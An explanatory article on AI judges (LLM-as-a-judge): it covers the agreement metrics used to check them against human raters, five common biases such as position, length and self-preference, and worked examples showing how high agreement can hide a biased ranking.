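# Biases of AI judges that agreement with human raters does not reveal

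## What an AI judge is and how it is checked against people

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers written by people or other models. It is often an ordinary model with grading instructions in its prompt, the written instruction it replies to, though some developers train models specially for grading. Developers use judges because open-ended answers are hard to grade by rule and human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is of little help when a question has many good answers.

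Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", the name that most researchers still use, and printed the prompts they gave their judges. A shortened prompt in the same manner might run:

> Below are two answers to a user's question. Compare how helpful, accurate and relevant they are, and ignore their order and length. Explain your choice briefly, then write A if the first answer is better, B if the second is better, or C for a tie.

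Suppose the question is why leaves turn yellow in autumn. According to answer A, the green chlorophyll breaks down and reveals yellow pigments that were already in the leaf. According to answer B, cold air dyes the leaf. The judge writes a few sentences of explanation and then a letter, which is its verdict. A verdict is one decision by a judge, and it can be a winner, a tie or a score.

### The three formats

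The prompt above asks for a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and chooses one. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes two other formats alongside it. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10. In listwise judging, it ranks a set of answers.

Pairwise testing requires many more verdicts as the number of systems grows, since ten systems form 45 possible pairs and fifty form 1,225. Comparing every pair of ten systems on 80 questions takes 3,600 verdicts, while scoring each answer alone takes 800. But Zheng and colleagues pointed out that scores can miss small differences between two answers and tend to shift when the evaluator switches to another judge model.

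An evaluator cannot safely convert a judge's results from one format to another. A judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then pick B when it sees the two side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. In any format, the evaluator can add a reference answer to the prompt, which helps most with questions that have a correct solution, such as mathematics problems.

### Where judges are in use

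Some public leaderboards use AI judges. MT-bench, built by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores a system's 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the average is the system's result. Other leaderboards use people. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) counts AI judges as a mainstream way to evaluate long research reports.

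Companies also use judges to test products. A team that rewrites the instructions of its customer-service assistant can have a judge grade the assistant's answers to a fixed set of test questions after every change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on this kind of testing, describes judges as faster, cheaper and easier to scale, and people as better at grasping subjective nuance and more aware of bias.

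A judge's verdicts can be used to train another model. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers have judges label answers for helpfulness, then use the labels to build or filter training data. A judge can also serve as a reward model, in which case training adjusts the other model to score higher.

### Checking a judge against human labels

Before relying on a judge, developers usually compare its verdicts with human labels, which are the choices people made or the scores they gave when judging the same items. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) identifies correlation with human preference as a common measure of pairwise judges' performance. The simplest check is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. If a judge and a person pick the same winner in 80 of 100 pairs, the rate is 80%.

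How ties are counted changes what an agreement rate means. Random guessing matches the label about a third of the time when the possible verdicts are A, B and tie, but half the time when the evaluator drops the ties. Evaluators therefore need to state how they counted ties. They also need a baseline, because people disagree with one another too. Evaluators commonly accept a judge if it agrees with people about as often as two people agree with each other, a standard that the first large agreement study, by Zheng and colleagues, helped to establish.

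Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects the agreement rate for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement rate, and Pe is the agreement rate expected if the two raters chose independently, each using every category at its own usual rate. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates Pe by multiplying, for each category, the share of items that one rater put there by the share that the other put there, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when the raters agree less often than expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that perfectly agreeing raters could reach.

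Suppose two systems, X and Y, answer the same 100 questions. A person and a judge each pick a winner for every question, with no ties.

| | Person chose X | Person chose Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose X | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Judge chose Y | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 5 = 80 questions, so Po is 0.80. The judge chose X 90% of the time and the person 80%, so Pe is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. If both had chosen X half the time and still agreed on 80 questions, Pe would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The same 80% agreement is much weaker evidence in the first case, because two raters who both usually choose X will often agree by chance. No single value of kappa is good enough everywhere, because kappa depends on how evenly the items fall into the categories.

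### From verdicts to a ranking

The evaluator then uses the verdicts to rank the systems. A system's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In the table above, X has a win rate of 80% by the person's choices and 90% by the judge's. With several systems, an evaluator can average each one's win rates against all the others, but this is fair only if they all faced the same opponents, because a system that mostly faced weak ones would look stronger than it is.

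The Bradley-Terry model deals with unequal schedules by giving each system a single strength score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, state it this way: if system i has strength γi and system j has strength γj, both positive numbers, then

P(i beats j) = γi / (γi + γj)

If X beats Y in three comparisons out of four, and Y beats Z in three out of four, then strengths of 9 for X, 3 for Y and 1 for Z fit the results, since 9/(9 + 3) and 3/(3 + 1) are both 0.75. The model then predicts that X will beat Z in 9 of 10 comparisons, even if the two have never been compared. In practice, software searches for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Leaderboards usually report the logarithm of the strength. Only the differences between these logarithms affect the predictions, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

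Chiang and colleagues fit the model to human votes, then rank each system by counting the systems that score higher and adding one. To allow for chance, they count a system as higher only if its entire margin of error is above that of the system being ranked. An evaluator can replace the votes with a judge's verdicts and use the same calculation.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two conditions for the method. Comparisons must be sampled without bias, and a chain of comparisons must connect every system with every other. The model also assumes a single consistent order. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X must usually beat Z, so no set of strengths can describe circular results like those in rock-paper-scissors.

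Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings of the same systems are, for instance one from a judge and one from people. It is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It does not depend on where in the ranking a difference falls. With ten systems there are 45 pairs, so two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two systems have a tau of (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96, and so do two that differ only in the order of the bottom two.

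### Five biases

A judge is biased when its preference depends on a feature that the evaluators do not intend to reward. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes such biases as predictable departures from the intended criteria. Five of these biases recur in research on judges, and the question about autumn leaves can illustrate each.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that picks the chlorophyll answer when it comes first, but picks the rival answer when the evaluator swaps the two, is choosing by position. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that the favoured position may be the first or the second.

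Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what the added content justifies. For example, if someone adds a paragraph to the chlorophyll answer that only repeats it in other words, a judge with this bias rates the longer version higher.

Style bias is a preference for formatting, tone or fluency that the evaluation is not supposed to reward. For example, a judge might compare two answers containing the same facts and pick the one with a heading and bullet points over the one written as a plain paragraph. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that this bias could disadvantage models trained on text with little markdown, the simple markup for headings, bold type and lists.

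An AI judge shows authority bias when a cited source, a credential or a label of origin changes its verdict without adding any evidence. This happens if the answer about cold air loses at first but wins once its writer adds "as leading botanists have established". A label that attributes the answer to a professor could have the same effect. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases automatically, lists authority bias and self-preference among the biases that researchers had previously identified by hand.

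Self-preference occurs when a judge rates its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. Suppose botanists find two answers equally good, but the judge gives 9 to the one its own model wrote and 7 to the other. Some researchers call self-preference self-enhancement bias, and *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a wider version in which a judge also favours other models from its own family. A judge's high score for its own answers is not enough to show the bias, since those answers may be better.

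Whether a judge's preference for length, style or citations is a bias depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A longer answer may deserve to win if the user asked for a thorough briefing, but the extra detail is unwanted if they asked for a one-line definition. A citation is a merit in a legal research tool if it leads to a real statute that supports the claim, while a vague appeal to experts gives the reader nothing to check. Bullet points can make instructions easier to follow.

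Evaluators often don't clearly separate the qualities a judge should reward from the features it should ignore. The pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues published tells the judge to consider qualities such as depth and level of detail, but not to let length influence the verdict. More detailed answers are usually longer, so the judge has to separate detail from length on its own. Researchers can check whether it does with a perturbation test, in which they change one feature of an item without changing its quality and see whether the verdict changes. Position is a simpler case, because the order of two answers in a prompt never affects their quality.

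### Random and systematic error

A judge can also make random errors rather than biased ones. If it reverses one verdict in ten at random, a system that should win 70% of its comparisons will win about 66%, because the reversals pull every win rate a little towards 50%. The better system will still tend to win more often than it loses. Random variation in the measured win rate shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. For two evenly matched systems, it is typically about 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons and half a point after 10,000.

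Systematic error favours one side, and more data does not remove it. If a judge's bias towards long answers raises a wordy system's win rate from 50% to 60%, the measured rate will still be near 60% after 10,000 comparisons, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number.

The table of 100 questions shows a pattern of this kind. The judge disagreed with the person on 20 questions, and 15 of those were among the 20 where the person chose Y. If the judge were equally likely to disagree on every question, most of the disagreements would be among the 80 where the person chose X. The agreement rate would be 80% in both cases because it counts every disagreement equally.

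The design of a test can sometimes turn a systematic error into a random one. If an evaluator always puts the same system's answers first, position bias will help or hurt that system in every comparison. If the evaluator randomizes the order, as Zheng and colleagues suggest for large tests, each system gets the advantage about equally often. Randomizing the order does not correct length bias, because a system that writes long answers does so in either position.

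## Studies that compare judges' verdicts with human labels

### The first large study

In a 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues had six models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, answer the MT-bench questions. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged answers to at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers. The researchers then calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen question, and how often two randomly chosen people agreed.

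GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and the researchers recorded a tie if the choice changed with the order. They reported agreement with ties counted as a third verdict, and again using only the votes that named a winner. They repeated the comparison on about 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, adding GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges.

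| Raters | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person (MT-bench) | 66% | 85% |
| Two people (MT-bench) | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person (Chatbot Arena) | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person (Chatbot Arena) | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 and a person (Chatbot Arena) | 53% | 84% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The MT-bench figures are for the first question of each pair, and the figures for the follow-up questions are similar. Zheng and colleagues concluded from the right-hand column that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

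Leaving out ties reduced the number of votes used to compare GPT-4 with people on MT-bench from 1,343 to 859. The excluded votes include those where GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the answers, so an item on which it showed position bias could not lower its agreement rate. Leaving out ties also made the weaker judges look closer to GPT-4. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's lead in agreement fell from 10 points to 4 over GPT-3.5, and from 11 points to 3 over Claude-v1.

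Matching the rate at which two people agree is also an easier test than it sounds. Suppose that on every question 90% of people would choose the same answer. Two random people would then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), close to the 81% on MT-bench. A judge that always chose the majority answer would agree with a random person 90% of the time. A judge that agrees only 82% of the time must be choosing the minority answer on one question in ten, yet it passes the test.

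Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement for each pair of systems. Excluding ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% when the two systems had similar win rates to nearly 100% when their win rates were far apart. An evaluator can therefore raise a judge's agreement rate by including more pairs of systems with very different win rates.

The researchers showed GPT-4's judgment to people whose votes differed from it. These people found the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreements may have been human mistakes, but a well-written explanation can also persuade people to change a correct choice.

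### Agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested how informative a judge's agreement rate is by running 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments, including repeated runs and tests for position and length bias. They turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to those models in ordinary use.

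The researchers used three sets of human labels. MT-bench supplied 2,391 comparisons that people labelled A, B or tie. JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, which the researchers showed in random order. The table gives the agreement rate and then kappa for five of the judges.

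| Judge | MT-bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85%, 0.51 | 96%, 0.84 | 96%, 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85%, 0.49 | 96%, 0.88 | 94%, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84%, 0.47 | 66%, 0.28 | 89%, 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 83%, 0.45 | 67%, 0.31 | 88%, 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 83%, 0.43 | 87%, 0.72 | 92%, 0.83 |

On MT-bench, all 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of items, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to agreement by chance, arguing that two raters who use three labels evenly agree by chance a third of the time, so an agreement rate of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

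This explanation is arithmetically wrong. If chance agreement is one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71, which requires both raters to use the same label for the great majority of items. That cannot happen if people used the three labels about equally often, as Norman and colleagues describe. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it.

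The agreement rate and kappa appear to cover different items. Norman and colleagues exclude every item that people labelled a tie from the agreement rate. They calculate kappa against the full set of labels, which on MT-bench includes ties, although they do not explicitly say that the tied items count. If they do count, a kappa of 0.48 implies that judges and people agreed on about 65% of all items, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties. It is also consistent with *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study of bias corrections, whose judges were right on 60% to 65% of 400 MT-bench items when ties counted as a third label.

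RewardBench has no ties, which allows a further check. When two labels are equally common, kappa should be twice the agreement rate minus one. For all 21 judges, the published kappa is within 0.05 of that value.

Most of the gap on MT-bench therefore seems to come from ties. If a third of the items are human ties and a judge matches 85% of the rest, an overall rate of 65% means that it matches only about a quarter of the ties. This is a real weakness, because the judge is adding differences between systems that people did not find. But it has little to do with lucky guesses, and an evaluator who reports only kappa could mistake one problem for the other.

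A kappa of 0.48 should also be compared with the kappa between people. If chance agreement is one third, the 63% agreement between two people in the 2023 study corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and GPT-4's 66% to about 0.49. By that estimate, counting ties lowers the scores of both people and AI judges, and GPT-4 scores about the same as people.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a less favourable result, using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters. On MT-bench, alpha was 0.478 between people and 0.396 between people and GPT-4, with raw agreement of 83% and 67%. These figures imply chance agreement of about 67% between people and 46% between people and GPT-4, so the two comparisons probably do not treat the same items in the same way either. Whether GPT-4 matched people on MT-bench depends on choices about ties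 that the published figures do not fully explain.

### Judges that change rank between benchmarks

Norman and colleagues' results show more clearly how much a judge's rank depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, where it agreed with the labels only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth on MT-bench to fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

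Part of the movement is noise. Neighbouring judges among the 21 on MT-bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average. Norman and colleagues publish no margins of error, but with 2,391 items the standard error of a single kappa is roughly 0.015. Much of the order on MT-bench could therefore change with a different sample of questions.

The larger differences on JudgeBench are harder to explain in this way. MT-bench labels record which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct. A judge can be good at predicting preferences and poor at detecting correct answers. GPT-4o, for example, matched 83% of the labels on MT-bench but 67% on JudgeBench, so a team that checked it only against preferences would know little about how well it grades mathematics or code.

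*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items with three human annotations each. People agreed with each other much more on this material than on MT-bench, with an average kappa of 0.80. The researchers first kept the 36 judges whose scores correlated strongly with human scores, then compared kappas, which left 27. Mixtral 8x22B was among the best, with a kappa of 0.813. In the study by Norman and colleagues, it came twentieth, twenty-first and nineteenth of the 21 judges. The two studies compared it with different judges on different tasks, but two teams that each relied on a different study would reach opposite conclusions about the model.

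### Eleven criteria in a Rwandan study

A single agreement figure can also combine criteria on which a judge does well with others on which it does badly. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked at the criteria separately. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions about patient care, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six other clinicians scored the answers to 524 of the questions on eleven criteria, from 1 to 5. Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than a point apart with a supervisor.

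The researchers gave five AI judges the same criteria and four examples of human scoring. They treated a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four criteria, MedGemma on three, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. The paper reports that GPT-5 met it on two criteria in one place and on one criterion in another. Gemini was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight.

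Averaged over all criteria, Claude's scores were close to the clinicians' but narrowly missed the study's standard for equivalence. Claude was a little too generous on some criteria and too harsh on others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. All the judges failed on potential for demographic bias, giving almost every answer a perfect score. The clinicians found such bias in some answers, though they did not always agree. The average would be of little use to a health service that wants to catch biased advice.

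The clinicians were an uncertain standard, because their average kappa with each other was 0.32, even after discussion. Kappa was 0.22 between judges and clinicians, and 0.53 among the judges. The judges' higher agreement with one another could mean that they are more careful than clinicians, or that they miss the same things, as they did on demographic bias.

These results conflict with those of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, where GPT-4.1 reportedly matched human experts on all 34 criteria. Williams and colleagues point to the design of the criteria as an explanation. In HealthBench, the judge decides only whether an answer meets a specific requirement written for that case, such as naming a medicine and its dose. In the Rwandan study, raters scored each answer on a five-point scale for broad qualities such as understanding of the local context. A judge has less room to differ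 from people when the criterion already contains most of the medical judgment. The Rwandan judges also had a simple prompt without local clinical guidelines, and Williams and colleagues accept that a more detailed prompt might have narrowed the gap.

### How labels vary with the people who write them

An agreement rate also depends on who the human raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined this using MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, and the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time.

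Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. These should be the easier cases, but the crowdworkers and the experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of them and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 MT-bench items, the people who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited gave different verdicts on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

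Jha then ran three AI judges on 2,500 MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The effect is modest, the three models come from two developers, and a smaller first run did not clearly show the effect for one of the models. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but has not tested this.

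The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. Jha had one judge repeat 500 comparisons, changing only the required verdict format, and the new verdicts matched the old ones just 47.2% of the time. An agreement rate applies to a judge with a particular prompt and output format, and evaluators cannot assume it will hold if either changes.

The six models ranked in the same order with crowdworkers' labels as with experts'. Jha attributes this partly to luck and to the wide gaps between some of the models. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would change at least one model's position in 28% of cases on a leaderboard of six, and in 86% on a leaderboard of ten. The estimate assumes evenly spaced models and uses data from only six, but it is a reason not to treat a stable ranking on a small leaderboard as proof that the labels are sound.

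### Biases in the human labels

People may also prefer an answer for its length or tone, and an AI judge that does the same will agree with them more often. The clinicians in the study by Williams and colleagues slightly favored long answers, and their odds of giving a higher score rose by 20% for each standard deviation of extra length. They also scored fellow clinicians' answers higher than language models' answers, with an odds ratio of 2.65. The researchers call this preference a bias, but clinicians who know local conditions may have written better answers.

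Other data on human preferences give mostly weak support for the same conclusion. In the dataset behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers that people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and somewhat more positive in tone. The researchers call the effect of length modest. In *compar:IA* (2026), the team behind a French government website for comparing chatbots warns that visitors may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, even when the information is similar, but the team has not measured the size of this effect.

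*JudgmentBench* (2026) tests the effect of length more directly. It takes pairs in which one answer was better by design and regenerates the worse one so that the better answer becomes the longer one. People then judged 300 matched comparisons. The paper still warns against reading the result as pure length bias, because length and quality may be naturally linked.

The same researchers found that the quality of human labels depended heavily on how they were collected. When people compared answers directly, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the quality ranking that the researchers had built in. The correlation was only 0.15 when people scored answers against a list of criteria. Such scores would be a poor reference for any judge, so a low agreement rate with them would reveal little about the judge.

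A judge can also favour length more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 test items. On 248 of these (59%), it chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one. This suggests that GPT-4o favours length more than people do, but the proportion depends on how often people chose the shorter answer overall. If people chose it on 59% of all items, a judge that made mistakes at random would produce the same figure.

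In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and the clinicians had the same odds ratio for length, 1.20, so comparing GPT-5 with the clinicians would not reveal their shared preference for longer answers. Claude's overall scores were the closest to the clinicians', but its odds ratio was 2.57. An evaluator who chose the judge with the best overall match would therefore have chosen one with a much stronger preference for long answers than the clinicians it was meant to replace.

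### Agreement rates and the scores of systems

Even when human labels are close to certain, a judge's rate of agreement with them is a poor guide to the scores it gives systems. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested this in an earlier paper also titled *Judging the Judges*. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, marked each answer correct or incorrect against a list of accepted answers. People found the task easy, and individual raters matched the majority view 98.5% of the time.

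Several judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave some systems a score more than 10 points away from the human one. A judge that disagrees on 10% of a system's answers can move that system's score by at most 10 points, so the 90% is presumably an average across systems, and the judges agreed with people less often on some of them. A single judge's errors also differed between systems. Gemma 2B, for example, scored some systems well above their human score and others well below it.

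Thakur and colleagues also used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Judges with a pi above 0.80 stayed within about 5 points of the human scores. But a rule that marked an answer correct whenever it contained an accepted answer had a pi of only 0.64 and still ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Mistral 7B, with a pi of 0.66, ranked them nearly as well. The researchers compare such judges to a strict teacher who marks every student down by a similar amount but still ranks them correctly.

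## Why a judge can agree with people and still rank systems wrongly

An agreement rate shows how often a judge's verdicts match human labels, but not which system benefits when they differ. If the differences mostly favor one system, the judge can rank it too high despite a high agreement rate.

### Two judges with the same agreement rate

An evaluator checks two judges on a set of answer pairs with human labels. In 70% of the pairs, one answer is clearly better. People choose it, and each judge agrees with them 95% of the time. The other 30% are close pairs, where the answers are so nearly equal that people split evenly between them.

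The judges differ only on the close pairs. Judge A tosses a coin, and judge B picks the longer answer. Both match half the labels there, because people's choices on these pairs depend on neither the coin nor the length. Each judge's agreement rate is therefore

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.665 + 0.150 = 0.815

This is close to the 81% agreement between two people that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-bench when they left out ties. The two judges also have the same Cohen's kappa, 0.63, if the evaluator randomizes the order of the answers, because chance agreement is then 50% for both.

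The evaluator then uses the judges to compare two equally good systems, X and Y. X always writes the longer answer. In 100 comparisons, 70 pairs are clear, and each system wins 35 of them. The judges' few errors on these pairs fall evenly on both sides, so the split does not change.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs won by X | 35 | 35 |
| Close pairs won by X | 15 | 30 |
| X's win rate | 50% | 65% |
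| Y's win rate | 50% | 35% |

Many leaderboards report strength in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Judge B's result puts X ahead by

400 × log10(0.65 / 0.35) = 400 × 0.269 ≈ 108 points

Judge B would also rank X above a better system. Let s be the share of clear pairs in which Y is better. Judge B correctly gives Y 95% of those and mistakenly gives it 5% of the rest, so Y wins 0.05 + 0.9s of the clear pairs and none of the close ones. Y's measured win rate, 0.70 × (0.05 + 0.9s), reaches 50% only when s is about 0.74. People would then choose Y in 0.70 × 0.74 + 0.15, or 67%, of all comparisons. Judge B therefore ranks X first unless people prefer Y in at least two-thirds of comparisons.

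A real judge is unlikely to favor length so consistently. If it picked the longer answer in 60% of close pairs, the result would be 53 to 47, a lead of about 21 Elo points. That is still enough to reverse the order of two systems that people separate by a point or two.

### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that length has no effect on people, although some studies of human labels suggest a small effect. Suppose people pick the longer of two close answers 60% of the time. Judge A still matches half the labels on close pairs, but judge B now matches 60%, which raises its overall agreement rate to 0.665 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 84.5%. An evaluator who chooses the judge with the higher agreement rate will choose judge B, the biased one.

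Judge B would also have a higher agreement rate than a judge that copied people exactly. In close pairs, people pick the longer answer 60% of the time, while judge B always picks it. A judge that picks the longer answer in a random 60% of close pairs matches a random person's label on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of them, and its overall agreement rate is 82.1%. Its verdicts give the same result as people's votes, with X beating Y 53 to 47, while judge B's verdicts give 65 to 35.

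Self-preference can also be hard to see because it affects few of the comparisons. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and any one system is in 9 of them, or 20%. Suppose a judge wrongly reverses 15% of its own model's comparisons in that model's favour. These reversals are 15% of 20%, or 3%, of all comparisons, so agreement falls by 3 points. The model's win rate rises by 15 points, and each rival's falls by less than 2. The drop in agreement shrinks as the leaderboard grows, and with fifty systems the same self-preference would lower agreement by only 0.6 points. If the judge reversed only close pairs, where either choice matches half the labels, agreement would not fall at all.

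The effect of position bias depends on how the evaluator orders the answers. A judge that picks the first answer on every close pair also agrees with human raters 81.5% of the time. If the evaluator randomizes the order, X comes first in about half the close pairs, and the result is about 50 to 50. If X always comes first, as it might in a test that lists the new version before the old one, the result is 65 to 35. If X comes first in 60% of the comparisons, the result is 53 to 47.

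Agreement on clear pairs can also be misleading. Suppose 70% of the pairs are clear, and the better answer is longer in 95% of those. A program that only counts words will match people on 95% of the clear pairs and half of the close ones, for an overall agreement rate of 81.5%. The evaluator can't tell from the agreement rate on this set whether a judge is assessing the quality of the answers or just their length. The difference would appear only later, for example when a developer trains a system to write longer answers that are no better.

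Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved a general version of this point. They started from the Bradley-Terry model and added a term for a feature such as length, so that the chance of a judge preferring answer a to answer b depends on

θa − θb + c(xa − xb) + κ

Suppose a model predicts a judge's verdicts by adding up each answer's quality, a bonus if the answer is long, and a bonus if it is shown first. If the quality of every long answer goes up by some amount and the length bonus goes down by the same amount, every predicted verdict stays the same. The comparisons therefore fit a judge that is biased towards long answers exactly as well as an unbiased judge comparing answers where the long ones really are better. On verdicts from real judges, Xu and colleagues found that 26 times as many comparisons added no information about which explanation was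 right. Position bias can be separated from quality because the evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs with human labels, GPT-4o-mini looked like a good judge only when length tracked quality. On the natural pairs, it picked the longer answer 55% of the time, the labels favoured the longer answer 56% of the time, and the judge agreed with the labels on 94% of pairs. LLMBar also has pairs in which the worse answer is attractive on the surface. In one such group, the labels favoured the longer answer only 13% of the time, but the judge picked it 40% of the time and agreed with the labels on only 58% of pairs. These pairs may be harder for other reasons too. But when researchers used the human labels to adjust the verdicts for length and formatting, agreement in this group rose to 86%, so those features probably explain most of the drop.

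### The case that biased judges can still rank well

If a bias affects every system equally, it changes their scores but not their order. Thakur and colleagues made this argument in *Judging the Judges*, their 2024 study of trivia answers, when they compared a judge to a strict teacher. A formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the argument exact. Let t be the true share of a system's answers that are good, p the share of good answers that the judge marks as good, and q the share of bad answers that it marks as bad. Then

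measured score = t × p + (1 − t) × (1 − q)

If p and q are the same for every system and add up to more than 1, the measured score rises in a straight line with the true score. For example, a strict judge with a p of 0.80 and a q of 0.95 would score a system at 57.5% if its true score were 70%, and at 50% if its true score were 60%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the better system stays ahead. The same formula applies to win rates, with people's preferences as the true score.

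A lenient judge can also rank systems in the right order. Thakur and colleagues estimated how often each judge reached the right verdict and how often it marked an answer correct in the remaining cases. For Mistral 7B, the estimates were 0.70 and 0.87. With those values, a system that gets half its answers right would score 61%, and one that gets 80% right would score 82%.

p and q may not be the same for every system, and the trivia study was a favourable test for the judges. The systems ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps between them were large. The prompts asked for short answers, which the judges could compare with accepted answers, so length, style and position could have little effect on the verdicts. Even so, the judges had trouble ordering the weaker systems.

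In a side test, Llama 2 70B marked many answers correct when they consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". A judge with that flaw would favor systems that give such answers.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) defend biased judges on other grounds. They argue that judges make most of their inconsistent choices on close pairs, where errors do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reversed verdict is stronger evidence of a judge's error when the two items are far apart in strength. If their strengths are 9 and 1, the model expects the stronger item to win nine times in ten, so a win for the weaker one is strong evidence of an error. If their strengths are equal, either result is equally likely, and reversals cancel out over many comparisons. Agreement rates and flip rates count every pair equally, so they include many reversals on close pairs that matter little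 to the ranking.

Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with simulated people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. Some judges spread their errors evenly, and others made more of them on pairs that were far apart. The judges' rankings matched the true ranking much less well when more of the errors fell on far-apart pairs. In further simulations, the differences between judges shrank when agreement was higher, and also when judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with people. The effect may therefore be smaller for judges that agree with people 80% of the time.

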